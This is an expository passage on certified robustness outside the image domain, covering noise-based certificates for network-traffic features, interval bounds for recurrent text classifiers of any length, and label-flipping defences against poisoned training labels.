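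The features of network traffic lack a common scale. An intrusion detector may combine packet lengths, time delays and protocol type. *BARS* (2023) argues that noise of equal strength in every dimension does not suit such mixed features, and fits the noise to the shape of the region where the prediction stays the same. *MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) handles both numerical and non-numerical features and replaces the single certified radius with a separate one for each feature.

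Uneven noise has also been used on images, but fixed patterns of it brought only small gains, and on CIFAR-10 they lowered certified accuracy. For traffic, uneven noise is nearly necessary, which supports the view that pixels' shared scale is an advantage.

Even a separate radius for each feature leaves out some attacks. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues distinguish changes that add to existing values, such as padding or delaying a packet, from discrete changes, such as inserting a dummy packet. An inserted packet shifts all the later ones, just as an inserted word does in a sentence.

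### Inputs without a fixed length

Most extensions of these methods to text kept the fixed input length of images. Jia and colleagues allowed substitutions but no insertions or deletions. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* notes that earlier verifiers for sequences also work with an input of a given length, so they need more computation as that length grows. The paper examines when interval bounds remain useful on texts of any length.

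The study looks at recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a set of stored numbers, the state. In some recent designs, such as Mamba and minGRU, each stored number h follows its own rule:

new h = a·h + u

The factor a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the words just read. If a is 0.9 and u is uncertain by 0.1 in either direction, each update multiplies the half-width of the interval for h by 0.9 and then adds 0.1. The half-width approaches 1 but never exceeds it, however long the text is.

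In older designs such as LSTM and GRU, the stored numbers feed into one another, sometimes with opposite signs. Interval bounds ignore the resulting cancellation, and the error compounds with every word. In a two-number example from the study, the true state never moves by more than about 4.7 times the largest change to an input, but after 50 steps the interval around it is nearly 23,000 times that change. In trained LSTM and GRU networks, the largest change to a single word vector that the bounds could certify shrank by a factor of more than 8,000 within 16 words.

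Training also had to change. An image network always trains on full-size inputs, but a recurrent network trains on short texts and may later read long ones. Training can then reduce the worst-case loss by making some stored numbers change so slowly that their intervals are still narrow at the end of a training text, but these intervals may become wide in a longer text. To fix this, the study adds a loss term that covers a passage repeated any number of times before the text.

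With this term and a limit on how slowly the stored numbers may change, a small minGRU-type network classified 83.7% of unaltered film reviews correctly. For 72.2% of the reviews, it had a certificate that holds for any number of copies of a neutral passage placed before the review, even if an attacker replaces words in the passage and the review with synonyms. The certificate covers only repetitions of one passage. When the study allowed arbitrary sequences of 8 or 64 different words before the review, it certified no reviews.

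### Training labels: nothing left to do with pixels

The defence that departs furthest from norm balls protects the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider an attacker who changes some training labels, for example by reporting legitimate emails as spam. They apply the noise to the training labels instead of the input, flipping each label with probability q and training a classifier on the result. The classifiers from all possible sets of flips then vote on a test example.

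If a share p of the votes goes to the winning class, the prediction stays the same as long as the attacker has changed at most

r = log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q)))

labels. With p = 99%, this guarantees 4 labels for q = 0.3 and 19 for q = 0.4. More noise gives a larger guarantee for the same vote, just as a larger σ does for images, but it also makes that vote harder to win.

Training thousands of networks for each prediction would take far too long. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead train a linear classifier on features from an existing network, which lets them bound the vote mathematically. The certificate therefore needs no random samples and has no failure probability. On Dogfish, a set of ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish, they report 81.3% certified accuracy against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%.

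This proof doesn't depend on pixels, a shared scale or nearby images having the same label, so the technical reasons for using images don't apply here. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention spam filters, product recommendations and fake reviews as likely targets, but they ran their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Dogfish, which were standard datasets in research on corrupted training data. The historical reasons are enough to explain that choice.
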